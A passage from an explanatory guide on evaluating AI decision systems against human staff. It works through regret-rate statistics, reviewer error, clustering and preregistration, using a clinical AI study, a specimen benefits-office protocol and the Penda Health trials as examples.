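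The AI withheld advice in 133 visits, when it estimated a middling chance that the patient needed an emergency department. Mistakes are probably most dangerous in such cases. Counting those visits as ties would lower the regret rate to about 8.8%, but wouldn't show how good the AI's advice would have been. Shahriar, in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, points out that the AI wasn't confident enough to advise in about a fifth of visits even after the researchers had selected simple complaints. Dinerstein (2025), in *Is the Chatbot Smarter Than Your Doctor?*, calls the study a "dress rehearsal, not opening night" and makes the same objection.

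The reviewers knew which plan was the AI's because the two came in different formats. Blinding would have been difficult but possible. In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, ten clinicians each judged lists of diagnoses and orders without knowing whether a model or a clinician had produced them.

K Health paid for the study, and Cedars-Sinai is its partner in the clinic. The article says K Health's employees conducted the adjudication, so HCPLive's *AI Bests Clinicians in Urgent Care Treatment Recommendations* (2025) is misleading when it describes the reviewers as "third party". Zeltzer, who works at Tel Aviv University, supervised the statistical analysis, and the academic and hospital authors kept control of the interpretation. These arrangements give some protection against a slanted write-up but can't correct any bias in the reviewers'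 scores.

The reviewers also read transcripts and never saw the video, so a physician who withheld treatment because the patient looked well may have seemed careless.

Scoring was hard even for these common complaints. A third reviewer had to join in 114 of the 199 nonconcordant visits, or 57%. The study reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.756, which suggests good agreement on the final scores. Reviewers had discussed their largest differences before settling those scores, so the kappa doesn't show how well they agreed when working alone.

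Shahriar asks whether the AI or the physicians gained from those discussions, and how often the reviewers reached a consensus. The article doesn't answer either question, although just over half of the paired scores came from visits with a third reviewer. Publishing the scores from before and after discussion would answer the first question.

Nobody followed up the patients, so the scores mostly measure whether a plan followed guidelines given what was in the record. Still, a modest bias among the reviewers wouldn't reverse the result. To erase the AI's lead, they would have had to wrongly favour it in about 22 of the 96 visits where they rated its plan better, and the physician's plan would have had to be better in all 22.

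### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

If an evaluator knows how often reviewers are wrong, a formula can correct the regret rate. Let θ be the true share of disagreements in which the human decision was better. Reviewers favour the human correctly with probability $q_1$ when the human was better, and favour the AI correctly with probability $q_0$ when the AI was better. The share of disagreements in which they favour the human is then:

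$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

The first term counts correct verdicts for the human, and the second counts mistaken ones. Solving for θ gives:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language models that grade other models' answers. The correction works the same way for human reviewers.

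In the clinic, reviewers scored the AI and the physician differently in the equivalent of 147.9 visits and favoured the physician in 52.2 of them, or about 35%. Suppose the reviewers were right 80% of the time, whichever side was better. The physicians' true share would then be (0.35 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.25. The reviewers would have overstated that share because there were more AI wins to misjudge.

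But unblinded reviewers may not make both mistakes equally often. The next table assumes that the ties are correct and that reviewers were wrong only about which side was better. All the accuracy figures are invented.

| Reviewers right when physician was better | Reviewers right when AI was better | True share favouring physician | Regret rate | Improvement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 35% | 11.3% | 20.8% |
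| 80% | 80% | 25% | 8% | 24% |
| 65% | 95% | 50% | 16% | 16% |

The last two rows have the same average accuracy, but in the last one the AI has no advantage. An evaluator therefore has to measure the two accuracies separately, using cases with known answers.

Measuring the 80% figures adds uncertainty. If they came from 100 such cases, 50 of each kind, the interval that Lee and colleagues recommend would put the true share between about 3% and 44%. Most of the added uncertainty comes from the cases in which the AI was better, because they are the majority. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten cases of each kind, then collecting more of whichever kind would narrow the interval most.

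The correction can also produce a negative rate, which is impossible. If the same reviewers had favoured the physician in only 15% of disagreements, the formula would give −8%. Three of four corrected rates fell below zero in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), where one of the two accuracies was based on three examples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative results to zero, but this doesn't make the estimate more reliable.

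The denominator, $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, is 1 for perfect reviewers and 0 for reviewers who guess. When it is close to 0, dividing by it magnifies every error in the inputs. A reviewer's accuracy in one setting may also not hold in another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), one model reviewer's $q_0 + q_1 - 1$ on biology questions was 0.18 when grading one AI's answers and 0.53 when grading another's. In Fiedler's tests, using one AI's calibration for both could make the worse AI appear better with high confidence. A clinic that measured its reviewers' accuracy on sore throats shouldn't assume the same accuracy for eye pain.

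### How precise the 11.3% is

Even with perfect reviewers, another month's patients would give a somewhat different rate. Zeltzer and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 9.0% to 14.2% for the regret rate, and 17.8% to 24.0% for the improvement rate. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way should contain the true rate.

With weighted groups, the standard error, which measures the typical size of the sampling error, combines the uncertainty in each group:

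$$SE = \sqrt{\sum_g W_g^2\,\frac{p_g(1-p_g)}{n_g}}$$

Here $W_g$ is group g's share of all visits, $p_g$ is its regret rate and $n_g$ is the number of its visits reviewed. Suppose all the regrets were in the nonconcordant group. Its share is 0.432, its regret rate is 52.2/199 = 0.262, and reviewers read 199 of its visits, so the standard error is about 1.35 percentage points. A simple random sample of 284 visits would have had a standard error of about 1.9 points. The study's standard error is smaller because reviewers mostly read visits from the group where regret was possible.

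Zeltzer and colleagues calculated the interval on the log-odds scale, where the rate p becomes ln(p/(1−p)), and then converted its ends back to rates. The usual method, adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, can give a lower limit below zero when the rate is small. With a standard error of 1.35 percentage points, the log-odds method gives 8.9% to 14.2%, almost exactly the published interval.

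This calculation treats the share of visits with a disagreement as fixed at 43.2%, but that share would also vary from month to month. Allowing for this variation widens the interval slightly, to about 8.7–14.5%.

The AI's advice was optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' in 67.1%. Treating these as two unrelated groups of 461 patients gives the 10-point gap a standard error of about 2.9 points. But the AI and the physicians tended to do well on the same visits, so using the paired scores reduces the standard error to about 2.4 points. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calls this a "free" gain in precision and recommends paired analysis whenever two systems answer the same questions.

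The standard test for paired yes-or-no results, McNemar's test, ignores the ties. If the AI and the physicians were equally good, improvements and regrets should be about equally common, like heads and tails. With b improvements and c regrets:

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{95.7-52.2}{\sqrt{147.9}} \approx 3.6$$

Chance alone would produce a gap this large in either direction only about three times in 10,000. This figure is approximate because the test is designed for counts of whole visits, and the data here are weighted averages of reviewers' scores. Without the urinary visits, z falls to about 1.5, and chance could easily explain a gap of that size.

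When counts are small, the choice between versions of McNemar's test can matter. The AI alone was potentially harmful in about 4 visits and the physician alone in about 13. The basic version gives a p-value of 0.029 for that difference, and the exact version gives 0.049. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against the exact version because it is too cautious. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and gives 0.031 here. Its false alarm rate never exceeded the intended 5% in their 9,595 test scenarios.

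### Eighteen physicians, not 461

All these calculations treat the visits as independent, but only 18 physicians handled the visits that the reviewers read. If one of them habitually prescribed antibiotics for colds, that habit could produce a dozen visits in which the AI's decision counts as better. The published intervals account for several reviewers scoring the same visit, but not for the same physician handling several visits.

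Statisticians call this clustering. If each physician has m visits, and ρ is the correlation between results for the same physician, clustering multiplies the variance by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 461 visits and 18 physicians, m is about 26. A correlation of 0.05 would more than double the variance and widen the interval for the regret rate to about 7.6% to 16.4%. At a correlation of about 0.1, the AI's overall lead would no longer be statistically significant. Miller found that allowing for clusters of related questions tripled the standard error on one AI benchmark but raised it by only 10% on another, so an evaluator has to check how large the effect is in each dataset.

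*Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* uses a version of McNemar's test that handles clusters. For each physician k, let $d_k$ be the share of visits in which the AI did better minus the share in which it did worse:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{\left(\sum_k d_k\right)^2}{\sum_k d_k^2}$$

A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If the AI had the same lead over all 18 physicians, the statistic would be 18. If its whole lead came equally from three physicians and it tied with the other 15, the statistic would be 3, which is not significant. The article gives no results for individual physicians, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth, but anonymised data are available on request.

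Formulas like this are less reliable with few clusters. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova found in simulations that standard intervals were too narrow in small samples, even after the usual adjustment for clusters. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, notes that a bootstrap is often more reliable. The simplest bootstrap draws 18 physicians at random from the original 18, allowing repeats, and includes all of each physician's visits. It then recalculates the regret rate and repeats the process thousands of times. The spread of the results gives the interval.

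The same program can include reviewer error by also redrawing the reviewers' accuracy each time, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* did with 82 scientific papers as its clusters. But no such method can do much about having only four reviewers. If two of them were unusually lenient towards the AI, having the same four score more visits wouldn't help.

### Severe harm that nobody has seen yet

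The AI alone was potentially harmful in an estimated 0.9% of visits, or about four visits. A Wilson interval, one of the methods that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small samples, runs from about 0.3% to 2.2%, without accounting for clustering or reviewer error. The true rate could therefore be about a third of the estimate or more than twice as high.

A finding of no severe harm is even easier to misread. The ordinary formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the evaluator had proved that the harm never happens. Zeltzer and colleagues calculated their intervals with a software function whose methods, according to RDocumentation, all fail when the observed proportion is exactly 0 or 1.

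Suppose an AI causes severe harm in a fraction r of cases. The chance of seeing none in n independent cases is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 cases and no events, r is about 1%. An AI that severely harmed one patient in every hundred would still have about a 5% chance of severely harming no one in a study of that size. Drug-safety researchers call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups, where the limits are much looser. Only 30 of the clinic's 461 visits were for eye symptoms, so even if the AI severely harmed none of those patients, a rate of 10% would still be possible.

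Ruling out a severe-harm rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases with no severe harm. The clinic took about a month to collect its 461 visits, so it would need roughly seven months to collect 3,000. If even one severe harm occurred, it would need more cases.

The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before being reassured by a count of zero. If reviewers catch only 80% of severe harms, the limit after 300 cases with none found rises from 1% to 1.25%. The limit also applies only to the kind of case that the study included, so finding no severe harm in 300 visits selected like these would leave the risk in the withheld visits unknown.

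## Rules fixed before the cases are judged

In the urgent-care study, the share of visits in which the AI did worse ranged from 0.9% to 43.2%, depending on how "worse" was defined. The study includes the full table, so readers can choose a definition. An organisation that publishes only one rate can choose its definition after seeing the results.

Suppose the benefits office has decided to go ahead with its AI only if the regret rate is below 5%. Its reviewers find 60 regrets and 10 undetermined cases in 1,000 claims, using a tolerance of £1 a week. A manager who wants the system then notices that 12 of the regrets involve less than £5 a week. Another 15 come from the 100 claims with blurred payslip scans.

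| Rule chosen after the results | Calculation | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count undetermined claims as regrets | 70 of 1,000 | 7% |
| Keep the £1 tolerance and all claims | 60 of 1,000 | 6% |
| Raise the tolerance to £5 | 48 of 1,000 | 4.8% |
| Raise the tolerance and drop the blurred claims | 33 of 900 | 3.7% |

All four rules are defensible, and the manager could sincerely prefer the last one, since five pounds is a small sum and it seems unfair to test software on a scan it can't read. An officer who fears losing their job to the AI could argue just as sincerely for 7%. If the office had settled these questions before anyone judged a claim, neither would have known which answer helped their side.

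### Charters, registries and checklists

Drug trials deal with this temptation by putting the rules in writing. The endpoint committees that decide whether a patient had a heart attack normally work from a charter. It names the members, defines each kind of event, lists the documents members receive, and sets out how they vote and who breaks a tie. The committee agrees to the charter before the first review, so nobody can change the definition of a heart attack after learning which patients might have had one.

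Preregistration extends the idea to a whole study. Researchers deposit a dated plan in a public registry before they collect or analyse their data. They can still depart from the plan, but anyone can compare the published paper with it. The protection is weaker if they register the plan after the study has started, as happened in Anthropic's trial of AI advice.

*AUDIT-AI*, a study of software that detects AI-written text, shows how specific a registered plan can be. Its researchers recorded and froze the version of each detector and set cut-offs of 25%, 50% and 75% in advance. Two raters classify where each paper came from before the detectors score it, and a third rater settles disagreements. The plan was in its seventh version by the time the researchers mapped it to a reporting checklist, so an evaluator can expect to write several drafts.

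Medicine also has reporting standards, which list what researchers should disclose. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* explains that DECIDE-AI covers early studies in live use and SPIRIT-AI covers trial protocols. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, DECIDE-AI was developed through a consensus process with 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reprints DECIDE-AI's 17 AI-specific and 10 generic items, which include a reference to any protocol and registration.

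A regret study in shadow mode is more like a test of diagnostic accuracy, because the AI's output reaches nobody and reviewers check it against a reference standard. Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed the matching checklist, STARD-AI, with more than 240 stakeholders and published it in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. Under STARD-AI, researchers should separate the cut-offs they chose in advance from those they explored later, for both the AI and the reference standard, and report how they handled indeterminate results.

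Using a checklist doesn't guarantee that researchers plan ahead. Researchers who filled in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* for one preprint left blank the spaces for the intended sample size, the registration number and the location of the full protocol. None of these standards defines "worse than the human", so an evaluator can borrow their structure but has to supply that central definition.

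### What bank regulators ask for

Banks have a longer tradition of checking models against results. In April 2026, US regulators replaced guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes "outcomes analysis", which compares a model's outputs with the corresponding real-world outcomes. If the errors fall outside performance thresholds the bank has set, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model.

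A regret rate needs that, but it also needs a human decision on the same case, which outcomes analysis as defined there does not include. A lending model could stay within its bank's thresholds for years and still do worse than the loan officers it replaced.

The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own. A footnote calls them "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to determine the controls on them through its own risk management. The guidance sets no enforceable standard even for the models it covers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which issued the guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve and a third agency, announced plans for a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

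In November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a framework that it considers more applicable to generative and agentic systems, which it calls "Super Intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no expectations for banks. The framework does suggest matching metrics and thresholds to the consequences of a failure, and monitoring rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. A bank that wants to know how often an AI agent would have done worse than its staff still has to write its own rules.

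### What the rules have to settle

The first rules set which cases count. The office should pick claims before anyone sees what the AI did with them, ideally at random as they arrive. Rules for excluding cases are harder to set. Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, which sets out SPIRIT-AI, ask for separate exclusion rules for people and for data. Their example is a patient who is eligible for a CT scan but whose scan is too poor for the AI to use.

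The blurred payslips raise the same kind of problem. A clerk could apply a written legibility test when each claim arrives, without knowing how the AI would have decided it. But the office still has to decide claims with blurred payslips, so they belong in the study if the AI would handle them in practice.

The office should describe the AI as exactly as it describes the cases. Cruz Rivera and colleagues want the protocol to state the AI's version, how staff obtain and select its inputs, and how its output leads to action. In their example of a skin-cancer system, clinicians remove a growth if the result is positive and the probability is above 80%. For a language model, the office should also fix the prompt and settings. If the supplier updates the model halfway through the study, the results from before and after the update come from different systems.

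"The human decision" can be ambiguous too. An officer may draft a refusal that a supervisor changes before it goes out, and choosing between the draft and the final letter once the results are known could raise or lower the regret rate. The office also has to say in advance which evidence will settle each type of claim, according to the four classes described earlier.

The rate can also depend on how long the office waits before judging the cases. Suppose a wrongful refusal leads to rent arrears within three months, but most overpayments are found only at an annual review. If the office judged after three months, it would miss most overpayments, so an AI that overpays would look better than it should. Waiting a year would give fairer evidence, but by then the supplier may have retired the version the office tested. The office can avoid much of this delay by judging awards against payroll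 records, which already exist. It can then follow evictions for longer and report them separately.

Severity weights are especially easy to adjust afterwards, because anyone who knows the number of regrets and improvements can work out which weights would produce a pass. People who haven't seen any results should therefore set the weights, and including someone who represents claimants would help.

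### Sample size and early looks

The office should choose the number of claims based on the decision it wants to make. Suppose it will accept the AI only if the study gives good evidence that the regret rate is below 8%. To be cautious, it counts undetermined claims as regrets. It also wants an AI whose true rate is 8% to have no more than a 5% chance of passing. With 1,500 independent claims, the AI then passes if at most 102 of them, or 6.8%, are counted as regrets.

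| True rate, including undetermined claims | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 6% | 91% |
| 7% | 40% |
| 8% | just under 5% |

An AI with a true rate of 7% meets the office's requirement but would probably fail. Giving it a 90% chance of passing would take about 6,000 claims. The office might reasonably decide that this is too many, but it should decide before the study, when nobody knows whether the AI will narrowly fail.

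The 5% figure holds only if the office checks the result once, at the end. Suppose the true rate is 8%, and the manager checks after every 300 claims and stops as soon as the AI would pass a 5% test on the claims so far. A bad result doesn't end the study, because the manager can wait for another 300 claims, while a good result does. If each check used only new claims, the chance of at least one false pass in five checks would be:

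$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$$

The checks share claims, so a bad result at one check makes a bad result at the next more likely. That lowers the chance of a false pass to about 13%, which is still more than twice what the office intended. The table gives approximate figures for evenly spaced checks.

| Number of checks | Chance of a false pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 17% |
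| 20 | 21% |

The easiest remedy is to look only once. If the office needs five looks, it can limit the chance of a false pass to 1% at each, which keeps the total chance at or below 5%. The AI would then need a stronger result to pass at any one look.

Checks that can only fail the AI don't cause this problem. Once 103 claims count against the AI, it can no longer pass, so stopping then saves the reviewers' time without risking a false pass. Cruz Rivera and colleagues include interim checks in their list, along with who may see the results and who decides whether to stop. Interim checks matter in a drug trial because patients may be in danger. In shadow mode the AI's errors affect nobody, so the office has much less reason to look early.

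Retesting creates a similar risk. Suppose the AI fails and the office tests two revised versions from the supplier on new claims. If all three versions have a true regret rate of 8%, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. A report on the version that passed should therefore mention the ones that failed.

### A specimen for the benefits office

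The invented protocol below uses the pass mark worked out above.

| Item | The office's rule |
|---|---|
| Eligible claims | 1,500 new housing benefit claims, chosen at random on arrival between 1 March and 31 May 2027 |
| Exclusions | Emergency advances, discretionary hardship payments, and claims that the claimant withdraws before a decision. Blurred or incomplete files stay in. |
| AI version and inputs | Version 3.2 with the prompt dated 1 February 2027. The AI gets the same file as the officer. If the supplier changes the version, the study ends and the office starts a new one. |
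| AI's action | The weekly award in the log, with a refusal counting as £0. A claim that the AI passes to an officer on the same day is a tie. |
| Human decision | The first decision that the officer signs, before any appeal. The officer can't see the AI's output. |
| Meaning of "worse" | The award is further from the correct amount than the other award, by more than £1 a week |
| What settles a claim | Payroll, bank and rent records for facts. For disputed rules, the regulations in force on the day of the decision. |
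| Follow-up | Reviewers use records that arrive within 90 days of the decision. The office reports arrears and evictions after 12 months, but these don't affect the pass mark. |
| Reviewers and ties between them | Two officers from another district score every disagreement alone, without knowing which award is the AI's. They discuss any differences, and a retired tribunal judge settles those that remain. They also check 150 agreed claims. |
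| Undetermined claims | They count against the AI for the pass mark. The report also gives the regret rate without them. |
| Severity weights | 50 if the worse decision refuses an entitled claimant, and 10 for anything else. Two officers, a finance manager and a tenants' adviser set these before the study. |
| Early looks | Nobody totals the verdicts for or against the AI except one statistician, who stops the study if more than 102 claims count against it. A clerk checks after 300 claims that the logs are complete. |
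| Threshold for action | The AI passes if at most 102 claims count against it and its weighted improvements exceed its weighted regrets. A pass lets officers see its suggestions. |
| Amendments | Only the audit committee can change a rule. It logs the date, the old and new wording, the reason, how many claims the reviewers had judged, and what the committee knew about the results. |

Counting undetermined claims against the AI stops the office from passing the AI by giving up on hard cases, but it also lets a reviewer who opposes the AI make it fail by calling claims undetermined too readily. Hiding which award is the AI's doesn't prevent this, because an undetermined claim hurts the AI either way. For each undetermined claim, the reviewers should therefore have to say what evidence is missing, and the judge could check a sample of these claims.

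The mark of 102 also depends on the claims being independent. If each officer handles about 30 claims and results for the same officer have a correlation of 0.01, the mark should drop to about 100. The office can write the formula for this adjustment into the protocol before it knows the correlation.

### When reviewers find their criteria by grading

A serious objection to fixing all this in advance is that people often don't know their standards until they have judged some real examples. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence of this from nine practitioners experienced in building software on language models. They used a tool that turns a person's criteria and grades into automatic checks. The outputs to be graded came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which had to identify and describe up to three well-known people or other entities in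 each of 100 tweets.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them began by failing any answer that included anything but proper nouns. After seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to pass those in which most of the entries were proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Although participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, they also had to grade outputs to work out what their criteria were.

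For example, suppose the AI and the benefits officer both award the correct amount, but the AI would pay it straight to a landlord whom the tenant has accused of harassment. The specimen defines "worse" by the size of the award, so the claim counts as a tie. Any sensible reviewer would object, but probably nobody would have thought of the problem before seeing such a claim.

This evidence is limited because nine people spent up to 40 minutes each on a task with loose standards they chose themselves, while benefits officers work from regulations. Drift should matter less when a payroll record can settle the question. But Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have prevented the drift, because their participants were adapting their criteria to the model's outputs.

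The rules should also be fixed so that the AI's performance doesn't influence the standard used to grade it. If reviewers relax "all" to "most" because the AI rarely manages "all", the regret rate could fall without any improvement in the AI's decisions. The office needs reviewers to learn from real cases, but also to stop changing the standard before they judge the cases that count toward the regret rate.

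An office can develop the rules on a pilot set before fixing them. Reviewers judge a batch of disagreements, discuss where they differ, rewrite the rules, and rejudge the earlier cases under the new wording. Teachers do much the same when they update a marking scheme and regrade the first essays. One of the nine participants thought the tool should make everyone look at "at least 20 examples first". An office would probably need more, since the rules tend to fail on unusual claims.

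The office then freezes the rules and judges fresh claims. The pilot claims can't count towards the result because the reviewers shaped the rules around them. A rule they wrote to deal with three awkward pilot claims will give sensible answers on those three, which is little evidence that it will work on others.

The pilot needs its own stopping rule. The office might end it once reviewers get through 50 disagreements in a row without needing a new rule. By the rule of three, up to about 6% of disagreements could still need a new one. If the main study has 300 disagreements, that could be as many as 18 claims, enough to decide a close result.

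Reviewers therefore need a way to object during the main study without changing the standard. One participant in the tweet study twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed fine, just to stay consistent with earlier grades. In the benefits office, a reviewer in that position should give the verdict the rules require and flag the claim as one where the rules seem wrong. The office can probably ignore three flags, but if there are 40, the rate may be precise but it measures the wrong thing, and the office should write better rules and run the study again.

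### New kinds of claim and changing standards

A pilot can't include a kind of case that doesn't exist yet. Suppose the government introduces a fuel payment in April, and 40 of the 1,500 claims depend on whether it counts as income. The protocol has no rule for that, because nobody knew about the payment in February.

Changes to the standard itself can be harder to handle. The specimen uses the regulations in force on the day of the decision, which deals with new regulations but not with a later court ruling that the office has been misreading an old one for years. In that case, an officer who followed the office's guidance made a reasonable decision but still refused someone who was entitled to the money. The protocol can specify whether reviewers should apply later rulings, but the choice changes what is measured, just as judging a decision by what was known differs from judging it by its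 results. Doctors face the same problem whenever a guideline changes between the treatment and the review.

A new version of the AI can also make the rules inadequate. Shankar and colleagues point out that criteria depend on the outputs people have seen, so any change to the model or the prompt can make the criteria drift again. A version that never misreads a payslip may make a different mistake that the old rules don't cover. This is a reason to repeat the pilot for a new version rather than just run the old protocol on new claims. The OCC framework takes a similar approach to risk, which Morrison Foerster describe as allowing a bank to assess each use of AI before deployment and again when something material changes.

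So the office will sometimes have to amend its rules during a study. The harm this does depends mainly on what the people changing them know at the time. If the audit committee excludes the 40 fuel-payment claims after they have been judged, the verdicts may have influenced its choice, which can't happen if it excludes them before anyone has judged them.

Suppose that under the original rules 105 of the 1,500 claims count against the AI, so it fails. The amendment removes the 40 fuel-payment claims, eight of which were among the 105. That leaves 97 of 1,460 counting against the AI, and it passes because the pass mark for that number of claims is 99. The amendment may still be right, since the office had no proper standard for those claims. But the report should give both results, the date of the change and what the committee knew at the time, so that readers can see that the pass depends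 on the amendment.

Cruz Rivera and colleagues decided in advance that an item needed 80% of the votes at their consensus meeting to be included in their checklist. An item on poor-quality input data got 73%. After a long discussion and some rewording, the group unanimously agreed to vote again, and the item passed with 97%. A second vote on new wording seems fair, and because they published both figures, anyone who disagrees can leave the item out.

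## What a measured rate supports in a deployment decision

Whether an organisation should act on an AI's decisions depends on what each mistake costs as well as on how often the AI does worse than its staff. Let R be the regret rate and I the improvement rate. Let ℓ be the average loss from a regret, g the average gain from an improvement, and s the saving per case from using the AI. Acting on the AI pays when:

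$$I\,g + s > R\,\ell$$

In the benefits office's 1,000 claims, the improvement rate was 11% and the regret rate 6%. If the average gain is £300 and the average loss £900, the gains come to £33 a claim and the losses to £54. That is a net loss of £21 a claim, so the AI pays for itself only if it saves more than that after its running costs. If all 10 undetermined claims were regrets of average size, the losses would rise to £63 a claim and the saving would have to exceed £30. An office that expects to save £25 a claim should therefore try to settle those 10 claims before it decides.

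The office should work out the condition with and without the saving, because the saving goes to the agency while many of the losses fall on claimants. If the AI saved £60 a claim, it would meet the condition even if it never made a better decision than an officer. Without the saving, this AI fails the condition, so any case for using it rests on money saved and not on better decisions.

### A ceiling on severe harm and a check on each group

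The condition also lets many small gains outweigh a few disasters. If the office counts an eviction as a £20,000 loss, saving an extra £1 on each of 100,000 claims would offset five evictions. An office that finds this unacceptable needs a separate limit on severe errors. It might allow no more than one claim in 2,000 in which the AI wrongly refuses someone the officer would have paid, and that person then loses their home. By the rule of three, showing that the AI meets this limit takes about 6,000 claims with no such case. Until it has that evidence, the office could let the AI approve claims and leave every refusal to an officer.

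An AI can also pass on average while failing one group badly. Here are the same 1,000 claims, divided by type of work with invented figures:

| Claimants | Claims | Regrets | Improvements | Regret rate | Improvement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 900 | 35 | 105 | 3.9% | 11.7% |
| Self-employed | 100 | 25 | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| All | 1,000 | 60 | 110 | 6% | 11% |

For self-employed claimants, the AI did worse than the officer five times as often as it did better. If the office sent these claims to officers, the regret rate over all claims would fall to 3.5%, while the improvement rate would fall only to 10.5%. At £900 per loss and £300 per gain, total losses would then equal total gains, so any saving from using the AI would make it worthwhile.

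Searching many groups for a high regret rate raises the chance of a false alarm, just as repeated checks raise the chance of a false pass. With 20 unrelated groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The office should name the groups that matter before the study and test any surprising result on fresh claims before acting on it.

### What happens when people see the output

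Nobody reacts to an AI in shadow mode, so the log can't show how people would react. Pan's *The Shadow Deploy That Proved Nothing* describes a chatbot that matches the old one in shadow mode and then does badly within a day of launch. The log held only the new chatbot's first answer to each user, because the user's next message was a reply to the old chatbot. Pan gives no data from a real launch, but the same problem could plausibly arise elsewhere. If the benefits office's AI asks for another payslip where an officer would have phoned, some claimants will give up, and the shadow log won't include those abandoned claims.

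The mix of cases can change too. Quicker decisions may attract people who wouldn't have bothered to apply before, and advisers will learn which wording gets a claim approved.

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tested the same AI live and in shadow mode at the same time. Its tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during visits. It showed green for no concern, yellow for advice, and red for a serious problem, which the clinician had to acknowledge but did not have to act on. Between January and April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians and ran it in shadow mode for the other half. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits.

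At first, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. Penda then coached its clinicians, appointed a champion at each clinic, and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. That share fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among the rest. Physicians who rated a sample of the notes, without knowing which group each came from, found a similar delay. Treatment errors were 4.3% less common with the tool in the first month, a difference that chance could explain, and 12.7% less common afterwards. Penda was still fixing the software during the first month, so coaching may not account for the whole change.

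Some of the problems involved timing. The software slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, which testing had not revealed. Clinicians found it awkward to act on advice that arrived after they had explained the plan to the patient. A shadow study would score that advice as correct no matter how late it arrived.

The clinicians also changed how they worked. Among those who saw the alerts, the share of visits whose first alert was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% among those who didn't. The clinicians who saw the alerts seem to have learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered them. A regret rate measured before the launch would have become outdated, because it would have compared the AI with how clinicians worked before they saw the alerts.

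OpenAI funded the study and helped write it. The ratings were also noisy, since pairs of physicians agreed on whether a visit contained a treatment error only modestly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.22). Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group who answered a follow-up call said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not significant.

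### The Penda trial

Another trial, focused on patients' health, followed almost immediately and ran from April to July 2025. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) reports that the trial randomised 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and analysed 9,347 patients. Experts judged the main outcome, which was treatment failure within 14 days.

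Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is misleading without the unadjusted figures. The adjustment is reasonable, because one clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and only 9% of the control group's.

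As in the earlier study, the notes improved more clearly than the patients' health. Reviewers of 2,000 visits more often rated the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate in the AI group. Better plans may have prevented a few failures, but the trial was too small to detect so small a reduction. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

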